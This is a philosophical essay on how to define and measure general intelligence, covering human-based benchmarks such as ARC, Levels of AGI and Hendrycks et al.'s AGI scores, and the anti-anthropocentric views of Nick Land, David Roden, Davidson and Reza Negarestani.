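François Chollet thinks a test for people and machines should assume only knowledge that people don't have to learn, which excludes language, the meaning of an arrow, and what a cat is. He designed the ARC puzzles to meet this condition. In each puzzle, the test-taker works out how one coloured grid becomes another.

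Chollet's list of core knowledge is less specific to humans than his talk of anthropocentrism suggests. Psychologists drew it up largely by studying human infants, but he notes that the knowledge is ancient and that many other species, especially primates, largely share it. It could still be specific to animals that move among solid things. A program that runs on a computer network, where files can be copied and a command can act on a distant machine, would gain little from assuming that objects affect each other only by contact. Chollet also concedes that nobody yet knows exactly what humans are born knowing.

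### Levels of performance and generality

Other researchers who use humans as the measure focus more on what a system can do than on how it learned. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, which classifies systems by performance and generality. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote the paper, performance is how a system "compares to human-level performance for a given task", and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level.

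*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the thresholds. A "competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system at the 90th and a "virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Below these is the "emerging" level, the highest that general systems had reached in about 2024. Each level can apply to a general system or to a narrow one, such as AlphaGo, which is a virtuoso at the board game Go.

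This grid separates performance from generality, which a single score would mix, but it divides performance much more finely. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to the grid because it treats a system as either narrow or general. They propose five degrees of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) developed the approach further for Google DeepMind. Morris was a co-author, as was Shane Legg, who had earlier tried to define intelligence without reference to humans. The paper lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and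 social cognition, combine the basic ones.

Burnell and colleagues propose giving a system and a large sample of people the same unseen tasks under the same conditions, then reporting the percentage of people the system beats on each of ten faculties. They measure only what the system accomplishes and don't require it to use human mechanisms. For instance, they don't test short-term and long-term memory separately, because that division describes the human brain and may not apply to a machine.

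### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". It tests for this with a total score based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which psychologists built from over a century of statistical work on human test scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes the model as a hierarchy with the general factor at the top, a set of broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

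Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the model into ten domains worth 10 points each. Their October 2025 scores cover two of OpenAI's models.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
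| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero on storing new memories, which the tests check with tasks such as recalling an address the user gave earlier in the day. These scores are no guide to current models, although *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still uses them.

The total score depends heavily on which abilities it includes. Chollet had argued that psychologists' lists of abilities were disputed and perhaps too anthropocentric to serve as a template for machines. He also wanted tests to leave out abilities that people acquire through experience, such as reading and writing. Removing the three domains closest to school subjects and weighting the other seven equally lowers GPT-5's score from 57 to 40 and GPT-4's from 27 to 13.

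The total also depends on how the domain scores are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* argues that extreme weakness in one domain should count heavily against a machine because it usually impairs a person's overall functioning. A geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores' product, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because it scored zero for memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. They also say that a system with a total of 90 but no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten domain scores.

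The ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues also differ from the ten faculties of Burnell and colleagues. Hendrycks and colleagues make speed a tenth of the total score and exclude physical skills. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their faculties because it depends partly on hardware, but they include motor control under generation. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* counts 16 broad abilities in one version of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, including smell, touch and movement. So researchers who agree to use humans as the measure must still decide which human abilities count.

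### Is human intelligence general?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun objects to calling human-level intelligence "general". Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in Paris in which he called AGI a misnomer because human intelligence is "quite specialized". According to the news site The Decoder, he said on a podcast in December 2025 that there was "no such thing as general intelligence" and that people's impression of their own generality was an illusion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

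Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* reports his argument that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. On this view, brains are "extremely general" even though no person learns everything.

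Yann LeCun and three colleagues (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) argue that AI should aim for specialised abilities beyond the human level. They remark that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only "with respect to human performance levels", since computers play far better (quoted in The Decoder, *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*). They say that even an idealised brain covers an "infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems, and that people feel general because they cannot see what they are missing.

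Each side chooses a standard that makes its answer easy. Any finite mind can solve almost none of all possible problems, so calling humans specialised in this sense doesn't distinguish them from anything else. Hassabis's standard is too generous, because a program that tried every possible program in turn could also learn a great deal given unlimited time and memory, and nobody would call it intelligent. It is more useful to compare how much minds can learn with limited resources, and across which tasks. Chollet had already described humans in those terms, as far more adaptable than their evolutionary history required but still specialised.

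The two sides therefore disagree partly about the word "general", but also about what to build. Hassabis keeps human-level AGI as a goal, and said at Davos in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" it (Fortune, 2026). Goldfeder and colleagues want systems that can learn to exceed humans "at anything important that we can do" and also do what humans cannot. Their replacement goal still refers to humans twice, and someone must decide what is important.

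In May 2026, The Decoder reported newer statements from both men. LeCun said that intelligence means solving new problems without prior training, which is close to Chollet's position, and suggested that current language models lack it. Hassabis said humanity was in the foothills of the singularity. His claim is about how soon machines will overtake people and doesn't address whether people are general.

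### Which humans?

Stating the standard openly lets critics dispute it. The standards in use differ. *Levels of AGI* uses skilled adults, Burnell and colleagues use a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult. Chollet considered his puzzles solvable because at least one of three "high-IQ" people had solved each of them.

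The choice of comparison group can reverse the result. Most adults cannot translate a contract from Finnish, so a system that translates it badly might beat the median of a representative sample of adults, but it would fall well below the median of skilled translators.

Using humans as the measure can also favor a particular culture. Hendrycks and colleagues include questions about the president of the United States, the Congress of Vienna and English punctuation, and acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral. A farmer who has never learned English would lose points for reasons that have little to do with how well she handles new situations. Chollet, who leaves out such knowledge, notes that cultures also disagree about which abilities make a person intelligent.

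These standards can exclude most of the people they describe. Burnell and colleagues single out a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were statistically independent, only one person in 1,024 would do that. Scores on mental tests are correlated, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, only about one person in eleven would. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered every tested area, which is more than a college degree implies. Their "well-educated adult" is a composite, and many generally intelligent people would fall short of it.

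*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Google DeepMind wrote *Levels of AGI* and still helps select its benchmarks and revise it, with no fixed procedure for either. A company that builds the systems can therefore influence what they must do to qualify. Burnell and colleagues partly address this problem by asking for independent checks on the tasks and the results.

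### What a human standard implies about other minds

Chollet's claim that a human frame is legitimate is easier to defend than his claim that it is necessary. In his own example of the longest tour, researchers could measure the length of each answer and establish that people solve the problem badly, so humans can assess performance on tasks that don't suit them. Researchers could build a test from such tasks, and his formula would work just as well with those tasks and a different list of built-in knowledge. They would lack a reason to care about the result, but only because of their own interests.

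Human test scores are also an incomplete guide to what intelligence requires. The statistical method behind the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model identifies abilities from differences between people, so it cannot detect an ability that every healthy adult has to the same degree. A machine might lack such an ability. It might also not need an ability that the model lists.

Hendrycks and colleagues test whether a system has the narrow abilities that humans have, and they distrust success that comes from compensating for a missing one. They call it a "capability contortion" when a model makes up for poor memory by keeping notes in a very long input or searching a database for facts it cannot recall reliably. People also keep diaries and look things up, so using an aid cannot by itself count against a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues also make a better objection, that long inputs take a lot of computation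 and fail when a task involves weeks of accumulated information. That objection is about success at tasks, so it would apply to any mind, and it would no longer hold if engineers made the workaround reliable.

Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and to give the people it is compared with the same tools. They admit that if a system searches the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures what the system remembers. They also think that some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to machines, and that machines will probably have abilities humans lack. Some machines already perceive their surroundings by lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A percentile among humans can't measure how well a system does something no human can do.

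High and low scores therefore support different conclusions. If humans are generally intelligent, a system that really can do everything they can do, including learning unfamiliar tasks, is generally intelligent too, however it works. A low score shows only that a system lacks some human abilities. An octopus would do very badly on all of these tests, but its score would not measure how many kinds of problem it can solve.

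## Intelligence beyond human reason: Nick Land and David Roden

Comparisons with people reveal little about a mind whose strengths people lack. Nick Land and David Roden think the problem goes beyond the choice of tests, because human reason may be a poor guide to what intelligence is. They disagree about how much anyone can know about nonhuman intelligence. Land thinks capital is already one such intelligence, while Roden thinks nobody can describe such minds with any confidence until some exist.

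### Land and the migration of thinking

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick from 1987 to 1998. According to *The genealogy of Nick Land's anti-anthropocentric philosophy* (Overy, 2015), Land wanted a philosophy free of every notion that comes from the experience of being a human subject. He started from Kant's argument that people know things only as they appear to minds like theirs, never as they are in themselves. Land uses "the inside" to mean these appearances and the thoughts, reasons and opinions that people form about them. Philosophers usually begin there and work outwards, but Land turns to "the outside", the material processes that produce things whether or not anyone understands them.

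His essay "Circuitries", published in the philosophy journal Pli in 1992, placed technology among those processes. In a passage quoted in *Spirit in the Crypt* (Le, 2019), Land writes that "the high road to thinking no longer passes through a deepening of human cognition". He thinks it passes instead through thinking moving out of people and into a planet-wide technical system. For example, a trader who once judged what a share was worth may now supervise software that trades thousands of times a second, and may not know why it made any particular trade. Land expects such cases to accumulate until it hardly matters what people think about technology.

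Tuomas (2022), in *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, reports that by the mid-1990s Land expected artificial intelligence to overtake biological intelligence within a few decades. This forecast doesn't depend on Land's philosophy, and Good had already predicted ultraintelligent machines in 1965. Land's distinctive claim is that the intelligence is in the economy that gets machines built, whereas Good expected it in a machine that somebody would design. In an interview that Tuomas cites, Land said that capitalism and artificial intelligence were the same process.

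### Why Land calls capital intelligent

In a 1988 essay, Land argued for a feminist revolt against capital. He came to admire it in the early 1990s, under the influence of the French writers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who had described desire as a kind of production that doesn't belong to any person. Land similarly saw markets as a process that works through people whether or not they understand it.

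As Le explains Land's view, capital selects what works by trying it out, whatever people believe ought to work. For example, a hundred bakeries in a city might all work slightly differently, with some baking at night, some buying cheaper flour and some delivering. Five years later, forty have closed because they didn't earn enough from customers to cover their bills, and newcomers are copying the survivors. Nobody had to know which method was best or why. Land adds that anyone who second-guesses the market runs into the calculation problem, an argument by the economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek that no central planner could gather and use all the scattered knowledge that prices combine.

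Land also gives money a part in this process. Every sale assigns a number to something, so traders have turned the economy into figures before any economist studies it. In *Crypto-Current*, the book on Bitcoin that he serialised on his blog from October 2018, he calls this an "intrinsic economic intelligence" that comes before all theory.

He also stresses feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback by turning the heating down when a room gets too warm. Capital works by positive feedback, because profits pay for better machines, which bring in more profits. "Growth is its essence," Land writes in *Crypto-Current, An Introduction to Bitcoin and Philosophy*. He thinks capital doesn't depend on any of its existing forms. New firms ruin old ones, sometimes whole industries at a time, and the process continues through their replacements.

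Many economists would agree that prices combine knowledge no single person has. It is less clear that this makes capital an intelligence. If general intelligence is success at many kinds of task, capital arguably qualifies, since the same process has produced vaccines, container ships and video games. But that process depends on billions of people reasoning. Bakers think about their recipes, for example, and customers decide which bread they like. The market selects among options that people mostly thought of, by a standard that mostly reflects what people want.

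Land could reply that brains also consist of parts, and that software is replacing more of capital's human parts. Tuomas, who is critical of Land, grants that automation makes this more than a fantasy. Even so, capital would be an example of intelligence without human reason only if it could do as well without people who reason, and no existing economy has run without them.

The idea of "what works" has a further problem. If it just means whatever the market keeps, then the market selects what works by definition, and nothing it did could count as a mistake. Suppose a lender grows for ten years by hiding its losses and drives its honest competitors out of business. Most people would say that the market had made a mistake and corrected it later. That judgement needs a standard other than success in the market at the time, which Land's warning against second-guessing seems to rule out. His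 emphasis on growth does supply a standard of a kind, because an economy that destroyed the conditions for its own growth would have failed by it. Tuomas makes this point by contrasting the climate crisis with Land's vision of endless acceleration.

### Bitcoin as a way to settle what happened

Bitcoin is Land's clearest example of a machine doing work that people had left to judgement. It is a digital currency without a central bank, which someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto proposed in 2008. Its designer had to solve the problem of double spending. Anyone can copy a digital file, so the owner of a digital coin might send it to a shop and then send the same coin to a friend. A bank prevents this by keeping the accounts and refusing the second payment. Bitcoin instead relies on many computers that hold copies of a public ledger, the blockchain, and have to agree on which payment counts.

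The computers reach agreement through proof of work. Computers called miners collect new payments into a block and race to solve a numerical puzzle whose answer takes a vast number of guesses to find but almost no time to check. The winner adds its block to the ledger and earns new coins. Each block includes a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so to erase an old payment, a cheat would have to redo the puzzle for that block and every later one, and overtake all the honest miners. The computers accept the valid chain that took the most work. If that chain contains the payment to the shop, the payment to the friend is void.

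Land calls this an "operational truth procedure", because it establishes which payment was real without anyone hearing witnesses or weighing reasons. He compares it with a web link. Philosophers have long disputed how a name refers to a thing, but nobody needs to argue about what a working link refers to, because clicking on it brings up the page. Le considers the blockchain a better way to establish what is real than philosophical debate, because it separates real payments from false ones automatically, while people in a debate can be biased or corrupt and may have to revise their conclusions.

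Land is right that Bitcoin settles the order of payments, which people used to settle by trusting an institution. But he makes a much larger claim when he calls the blockchain "the ultimate criterion of credible existence". If a thief copies the secret key to a woman's coins and sends the coins to himself, the ledger will show a valid payment that everyone can agree took place, but it won't show that he stole the key. If he then buys a bicycle with the coins, the ledger won't show whether it arrived. Putting more information on the blockchain would not help, since somebody has to enter it, and a false entry is as hard to erase as a true one.

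People also decide which rules the ledger follows. In August 2010 a software error let someone create billions of bitcoins in a system that was meant to allow only 21 million. Developers corrected the program, and miners moved to a version of the ledger that left out the new coins. The original version was valid under the rules the software applied at the time, but people rejected it because they judged those rules to be wrong.

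### The charge of mistaking a part for the whole

Land uses Bitcoin to argue against philosophers who equate intelligence with reasoned discussion, above all Negarestani, who has also criticized Land. He thinks they mistake one local form of intelligence, the one humans happen to use, for all intelligence. He grants that language may have more than accidental advantages, but denies that these guarantee it "a durable supremacy" (quoted in Le).

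This is a sound warning against generalising from humans alone. But to show that discussion is a local form, Land needs an example of something that succeeds at many kinds of task without it. Bitcoin does only one job, as Deep Blue did, and although capital does many, people talk to each other at every stage.

Le offers connectionist networks as another candidate. In these networks, complex behaviour arises from simple linked units instead of explicit symbolic rules. This describes how a system works internally, but not what it must do to be intelligent. Humans give reasons even though their brains are also networks of fairly simple units.

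Land is also a leading thinker of neoreaction, a far-right authoritarian movement, and the critic Benjamin Noys finds it unsurprising that Land celebrates Bitcoin for dissolving social solidarity. Land himself says that his politics and his philosophy translate into each other. But his political preferences don't affect whether markets can sort good methods from bad without anyone's judgement. Someone who wanted to tax and regulate capital heavily could accept his description of how capital works.

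### Roden and the wide human

In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) argues only that descendants of present-day humans could cease to be human through a history of technical change. He doesn't try to say what intelligence beyond the human would be. He must then explain what ceasing to be human would involve, and he rejects several familiar answers.

One way to define posthumans is to say that humans have an essence, such as rationality, and that posthumans would lack part of it. Roden replies that essences play no role in the best scientific explanations of how living things and technologies came about. Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with some central capacity far beyond what any current human could reach unaided. Roden thinks this assumes too much about the direction of change. For example, the Borg in *Star Trek* have great collective power, but they get it by suppressing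 the individual members' ability to reflect and act for themselves, so it's hard to call them simply enhanced. The bioethicist Nicholas Agar would define posthumans as a population that no longer breeds with ordinary humans, but this doesn't help classify beings that don't breed.

Roden's own answer begins with the "wide human", his term for the worldwide network of people, domesticated animals, tools, languages, laws and cities. Something belongs to the network if it depends on the network to keep working and contributes to it in return. Mobile phones and toothbrushes are therefore wide humans, while only members of *Homo sapiens* are also narrowly human. Roden uses this odd terminology because much of what people can do depends on the network. For example, people's inborn number sense can't handle long division, and they manage it only because they have inherited written numerals and a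 method.

A wide human descendant is anything that part of this network produces by a technical process, or anything that such a descendant produces in turn. It is posthuman if technical change has enabled it to leave the network and to function and reproduce independently, or if it descends from something that has done so. Roden calls this the disconnection thesis. A pet dog that joins a wild pack does not qualify, because technical change did not make it independent. Current AI systems do not qualify either, because people have to build, maintain and power them.

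This definition makes disconnection a matter of independence, so whether a posthuman is intelligent is a separate question. A program that outperformed every living scientist would still belong to the wide human if it needed engineers and a power station. Machines that repaired and copied themselves on the seabed, using heat from volcanic vents, would be posthuman even if they were no more intelligent than crabs. Roden thinks beings with less than human abilities are unlikely to disconnect, though he doesn't rule it out.

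The definition also separates Roden from Land. Roden says that financial markets depend on people much as an animal depends on its vital organs, so capital today has not left the wide human. He does mention a story in which it has, Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, where software agents trade too fast for any conscious person to keep up and pulverise inhabited planets to put the material to more "productive" use. Land would see this tendency as already at work. Roden treats it as one imagined outcome among many and takes no view on which is likely.

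### Why Roden makes no predictions

Roden's caution rests on diachronic emergence, an idea from the philosophy of science. A result is emergent in this sense if nobody can work it out from the starting conditions without letting the process run. Roden thinks it plausible that the first disconnection would be emergent in this way. Afterwards, observers could predict further cases of the same kind. He concludes that people who want to judge whether posthuman lives would be good or bad have an interest in making posthumans or becoming them.

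Roden compares the technologies that might lead to disconnection with controlled nuclear fusion, which only a working prototype would prove feasible. The comparison also suggests a limit to his argument, because physicists who have never seen a fusion power station can still say a good deal about one, such as what fuel it would use and that it would give off heat. We can know some of what must be true of something if it exists without knowing whether it is possible or how to build it. Roden therefore needs another argument to show that minds are different.

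### Bounded and unbounded posthumanism

In *Posthuman Life* (2014) and the essay "On Reason and Spectral Machines" (2017), Roden asks whether there are limits to how strange posthumans could be. Bounded posthumanists hold that every agent must share certain structures with humans, and that philosophers can identify these in advance. A follower of Kant might say that every agent must experience a world of lasting objects in space and time. The American philosopher Robert Brandom holds that full agents must be able to make claims and answer for them. Unbounded posthumanists, including Roden, say that nobody has established any such limit, so people will learn what posthuman agents are like only by encountering or building them.

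Roden cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who traces the human sense of self partly to having all one's senses and limbs in a single body. A swarm of separate moving units might have experiences without having a self. Roden also imagines successors to humans who share thoughts directly, in a rich form that uses no sentences, and gradually lose the use of language. They might then have no beliefs in the usual philosophical sense of states that a sentence can express, such as the belief that Lima is in Peru.

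Roden does not claim that such beings would be impossible to understand. He argues that because humans have no essence, there is no fixed set of things that they are essentially unable to understand. This argument is weak, because a limit on understanding does not require an essence. A cat will never follow a game of chess, whether or not cats have an essence, and humans might be just as unable to understand some posthumans. Roden's better argument is that whoever could create posthumans might also be able to create go-betweens who could think in both the human way and the posthuman one.

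Roden's case against limits has two parts, because philosophers have looked for limits in two places. Some look at their own experience and try to describe what any experience must be like. Roden replies that experience has "dark" features, which people can have without understanding them. For example, someone who compares two similar shades of red side by side can see that they differ, but if she sees one of them alone an hour later, she may not know which it is. Her experience contained a detail that she could neither remember nor describe. Time also seems to flow smoothly, but introspection doesn't reveal whether experience is continuous or comes in very short steps. Roden argues that if people know so little about their own experience, they cannot say what all experience must be like.

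This is a good reason to distrust claims that rest on introspection alone, but it doesn't show that all of them are false, since partial knowledge can include knowledge of a limit. Someone may know very little about triangles and still know that none of them has four sides. A Kantian would add that the argument for lasting objects is about what anyone would need in order to tell a change in the world from a change in themselves, not about what experience feels like.

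### Davidson's argument against untranslatable minds

Other philosophers look for limits in interpretation, the work of making sense of someone else. The American philosopher Donald Davidson made the most influential argument of this kind in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), where he rejects the idea that a way of thinking could be largely true of the world but impossible to translate into ours.

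Davidson assumes that having a system of concepts goes with having a language. A wholly alien system would then be a language whose sentences were mostly true but which we could not translate. He thinks we have no clear idea what that would mean. The best account of truth he knows, by the logician Alfred Tarski, connects each sentence of another language with one of our own. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Without a translation, we have nothing to put after "if and only if", so we cannot explain what it would be for the foreign sentence to be true.

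Davidson's second argument concerns a language that we could translate only in part. An interpreter has to work out what a stranger means and what she believes at the same time, and can do so only by assuming that she is right about most ordinary things. In his example, a friend with good eyesight watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl", a similar boat with its rear mast in a different position. It is usually more sensible to conclude that the friend uses the word differently than that he is wrong about what he can plainly see. Disagreement makes sense only against a background of agreement, so nobody could discover a speaker who disagreed with them about nearly everything.

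This creates a dilemma for unbounded posthumanism. If humans can interpret a posthuman, it shares much of their picture of the world, but if they can't, they have no evidence that it is thinking.

Roden replies that Davidson's argument concerns beings with beliefs and a language, and that posthumans might think in some other way. Davidson would answer that this is not really thinking. According to Roden, Davidson held that nobody can have a belief without understanding that it might be mistaken, and that this understanding requires a shared language. But this is a claim about belief, and swarms or beings that don't think in sentences could lack beliefs and still solve problems.

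Roden's other reply, which I find the stronger of the two, concerns the interpreter.

Davidson says a thinker must be interpretable, but he doesn't say by whom. If the interpreter has to be human, he has assumed the limit he set out to prove. If any possible interpreter will do, including other posthumans, the requirement rules out very little. In the 2017 essay, Roden makes the same complaint about Brandom, who explains thought through a community whose members hold each other to their commitments. Roden asks how creatures without language could have started such a practice. Brandom can describe their early behaviour as following norms only by appealing to how a suitable observer would interpret it, and he doesn't say what makes an observer suitable.

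Davidson had considered something close to Roden's go-betweens. Suppose we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us so, we would have reason to wonder whether we had understood their Saturnian correctly.

However, a go-between could earn trust in another way. She might repeatedly predict what the posthumans would do next, or bring back their design for a pump that worked better than any human one. People would then have good evidence that the posthumans were solving problems, even if no one could translate anything they said. This would be evidence of intelligence, though it would not establish that the posthumans had true beliefs, which is what Davidson's argument is about.

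### What "agent" and "intelligence" still mean

If nothing could be said in advance about posthumans, calling them agents would tell us nothing. Roden avoids this problem in *Posthuman Life* by describing agency in terms of functional autonomy rather than psychology. Functional autonomy is roughly a system's ability to put other things to use for itself and to become useful to other things. Unbounded posthumanism therefore doesn't require agents to have selves, beliefs or reasons, but it does require some independence. Bacteria have this independence to some degree, so the requirement is hardly modelled on humans.

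Recognizing intelligence takes more than this. Suppose the machines on the seabed start arranging rocks in long rows. A visitor who doesn't know what the rows are for can't tell whether the machines are succeeding, failing or malfunctioning. If intelligence is success at many kinds of task, an observer has to identify the tasks, which takes some interpretation, though not necessarily translation. People can see that a beaver is holding back water without attributing any sentences to it, but they have to find a purpose that its actions serve, so a weaker version of Davidson's point holds.

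Some tasks are easier to identify, because anything that maintains itself has to get energy and repair damage. Observers could watch what the machines did when a vent went cold. If the same machines soon found another source of energy, by a method that neither they nor their makers had used before, that would be evidence of efficient learning, which is what Chollet means by intelligence. If most stopped working and only those that already had suitable parts survived, that would look more like natural selection. People can say in advance what would count as evidence, even though nobody can know the result. The test would still miss a mind whose abilities had nothing to do with its upkeep, such as one that proved theorems and never communicated them.

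Roden can accept such a test and remain cautious, since it defines what observers mean by "intelligent" but leaves open what posthumans will be like. Land is less cautious, arguing that every goal commits an agent to pursuing intelligence. This places a condition on all possible agents, including those no one has encountered. The condition may not be human-specific, but Roden's question about how anyone could know such a thing also applies to Land's claim.

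## Reza Negarestani's separation of necessary from accidental human traits

The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani also sets conditions that every general intelligence must meet and proposes a method for finding them. He starts with humans, because they are the general intelligence people know best, and asks which human traits any such intelligence would need. He thinks giving and assessing reasons is one of them. He regards many others as accidental, including the human body, the grammar of human languages and perhaps even the human sense of time. He thinks philosophy and the sciences have to separate the necessary traits from the accidental ones, and he expects the results to change how people see themselves as well as how they design machines.

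According to Le, Negarestani wrote his first book, *Cyclonopedia* (2008), under Land's influence and later turned to Hegel, Sellars and Brandom. Negarestani set out rational inhumanism in a two-part essay, "The Labor of the Inhuman" (2014). He developed it in *Intelligence and Spirit* (Sequence Press, 2018), which follows an imaginary robot as it learns to talk and reason.

### How reasoning revises the human

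In the first part of the essay, Negarestani separates sentience from sapience. A sentient creature responds reliably to what it senses, while a sapient one can also acknowledge a rule. A falling stone conforms to the law of gravity but cannot acknowledge it, whereas a driver can acknowledge a speed limit, break it, dispute the fine and campaign for a higher one. Sapience depends on what something can do, whatever it is made of, so a machine could in principle be sapient.

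Anyone who accepts a principle is also committed to its consequences, including those they didn't foresee. Suppose a woman believes that every animal that can suffer deserves protection, then reads convincing evidence that fish suffer. She has to accept that fish deserve protection, give up the principle or justify an exception. Negarestani (2014), in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II*, treats humanism as a commitment of this kind. People who value humans for their ability to reason have to accept the conclusions of reasoning, even when it shows that a trait they are proud of is unimportant. He wonders whether "human" would still be a useful word for what remained after many such revisions.

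Negarestani relies here on what he calls the autonomy of reason, the idea that only reasoning can assess or correct reasoning. In his view, people developed reason through shared practices, but the origin of a practice does not settle whether its results are correct. For example, merchants may have worked out much of arithmetic to keep their accounts, but that history has no bearing on whether 91 is prime.

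This is a good reply to someone who offers reasons for ignoring reason, but it doesn't apply to something that never argues. It therefore cannot establish by itself that every general intelligence must reason.

### Antihumanism as a hidden humanism

Negarestani accuses antihumanists of sharing the picture of humanity that they attack. He says this most bluntly in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), an openly polemical essay that he wrote to read aloud. He says traditional humanists and antihumanists both treat the human as a finished object, which the first group admires and the second wants to destroy.

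In 2014 Negarestani had traced the mistake to theology. Religious thinkers gave humans a special glory, and antihumanists who reject that glory conclude that nothing distinctive about humans matters. Negarestani thinks this doesn't follow, because humans might deserve no reverence and still have an ability that makes a great difference to what they can do.

In his talk *An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI*, Negarestani says that AGI should mirror what humans can do but diverge from the particular way they experience the world. The abilities it should mirror include judging, valuing, acting on knowledge that can deepen, revising oneself, and dealing deliberately with others, whether by negotiation or by threats and plots.

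Negarestani calls the things that shape human experience "transcendental structures", after Kant's word for the conditions that make experience possible. They include the nervous system, the way the body moves, languages, scientific theories, economies and cultures. People find these structures hard to notice because they depend on them for every observation, including observations of themselves. As a result, they may mistake the structures' effects for features of the world.

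Identifying which human traits are accidental takes science and argument. Negarestani argues that antihumanists have given up both by dismissing reason as one more human peculiarity. Because they reject human traits wholesale, they never sort them, and the ones they overlook end up in their picture of the machine. Suppose a novelist wants to invent a mind with nothing human about it. She takes away language, morality and self-doubt, and is left with something that expands, competes and eliminates its rivals. She may think she has removed everything human, but she has kept competition, which has a long history in humans and other animals, because she assumed it was simply what intelligence does.

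In the Triple Ampersand essay, Negarestani finds this pattern in stories that imagine the inhuman as a wolf or some other perfect predator. He grants that hunting and being hunted probably helped produce some mental skills, such as deceiving others and anticipating where a moving target will go. But he denies that we can learn what a skill is, or what standard to judge it by, from how it originated.

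Negarestani's charge applies to anyone who rejects human traits as a package, since that requires a fixed list of them. It applies poorly to Roden, who denies that humans have an essence and leaves open whether posthumans would reason. Negarestani also claims that antihumanists are more likely than others to project human traits, but he offers only an explanation and doesn't compare cases. Rationalists can project too, since a philosopher who spends his life arguing may find it natural to treat argument as central to intelligence.

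People need reasons to establish that a trait is local, but the charge doesn't show that every intelligence needs them. Similarly, biologists need microscopes to study bacteria, but it doesn't follow that bacteria need microscopes.

### Superintelligence and self-knowledge

The same charge applies to accounts of superintelligence that describe a system which acts on its own, pursues goals and keeps improving itself, yet has nothing in common with a human mind. On Negarestani's view, this description is already based largely on humans. To improve itself, an agent needs some idea of what it is, what it could become and which changes would be for the better.

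In *Reengineering Philosophy*, an edited conversation from the launch of Negarestani's book in New York in November 2018, the book's editor, Robin Mackay, asks him what it means to be on the side of intelligence. Negarestani replies that no quantity of facts would be enough for an intelligence to function, because it must also distinguish facts from values. For that it needs what he calls self-conception, an idea of what it is. This idea gives it grounds for changing, and each change gives it a new idea of itself.

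But "self-improvement" can mean something much simpler. A program can rewrite its own code in many ways, time each version and keep the fastest, which takes a clock and a rule but no idea of itself. If the fastest version gives a wrong answer once in every thousand runs, the rule still works as long as the programmers specified how much accuracy to trade for speed. Otherwise, someone or something has to decide whether the faster version is better, and for what purpose. Negarestani's argument applies to a machine that makes such decisions for itself. A machine that only improved its score on a measure chosen by someone else could become very powerful without self-knowledge.

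### Hard parochialism

Many researchers hope to reach general intelligence by combining simpler abilities. Animals recognise patterns, find their way around and solve problems, and engineers can already reproduce much of this. In the talk, Negarestani uses "hard parochialism" for the view that general intelligence differs from such behaviour only in quantity, so that enough of these abilities, properly connected, would produce it. He also applies the term to people who expect general intelligence to come from statistical learning alone, or from copying the physical brain.

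Negarestani calls people who see intelligence all over nature "hard parochialists" because they started with a narrow picture of the human and never examined it. Sceptics who say that no machine could ever have a mind start with the same picture, but they add to it by tying the mind to human biology or to the human form of experience, so that no machine could qualify. Hard parochialists remove so much from it that "general intelligence" no longer distinguishes anything.

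Negarestani calls his own starting point "soft parochialism", which means reproducing the functions of human reasoning, whatever the machine is made of. He considers this necessary but insufficient, because engineers who copy human functions may also copy local human traits. So he thinks they need a critical study of human experience, which he expects to continue alongside their work.

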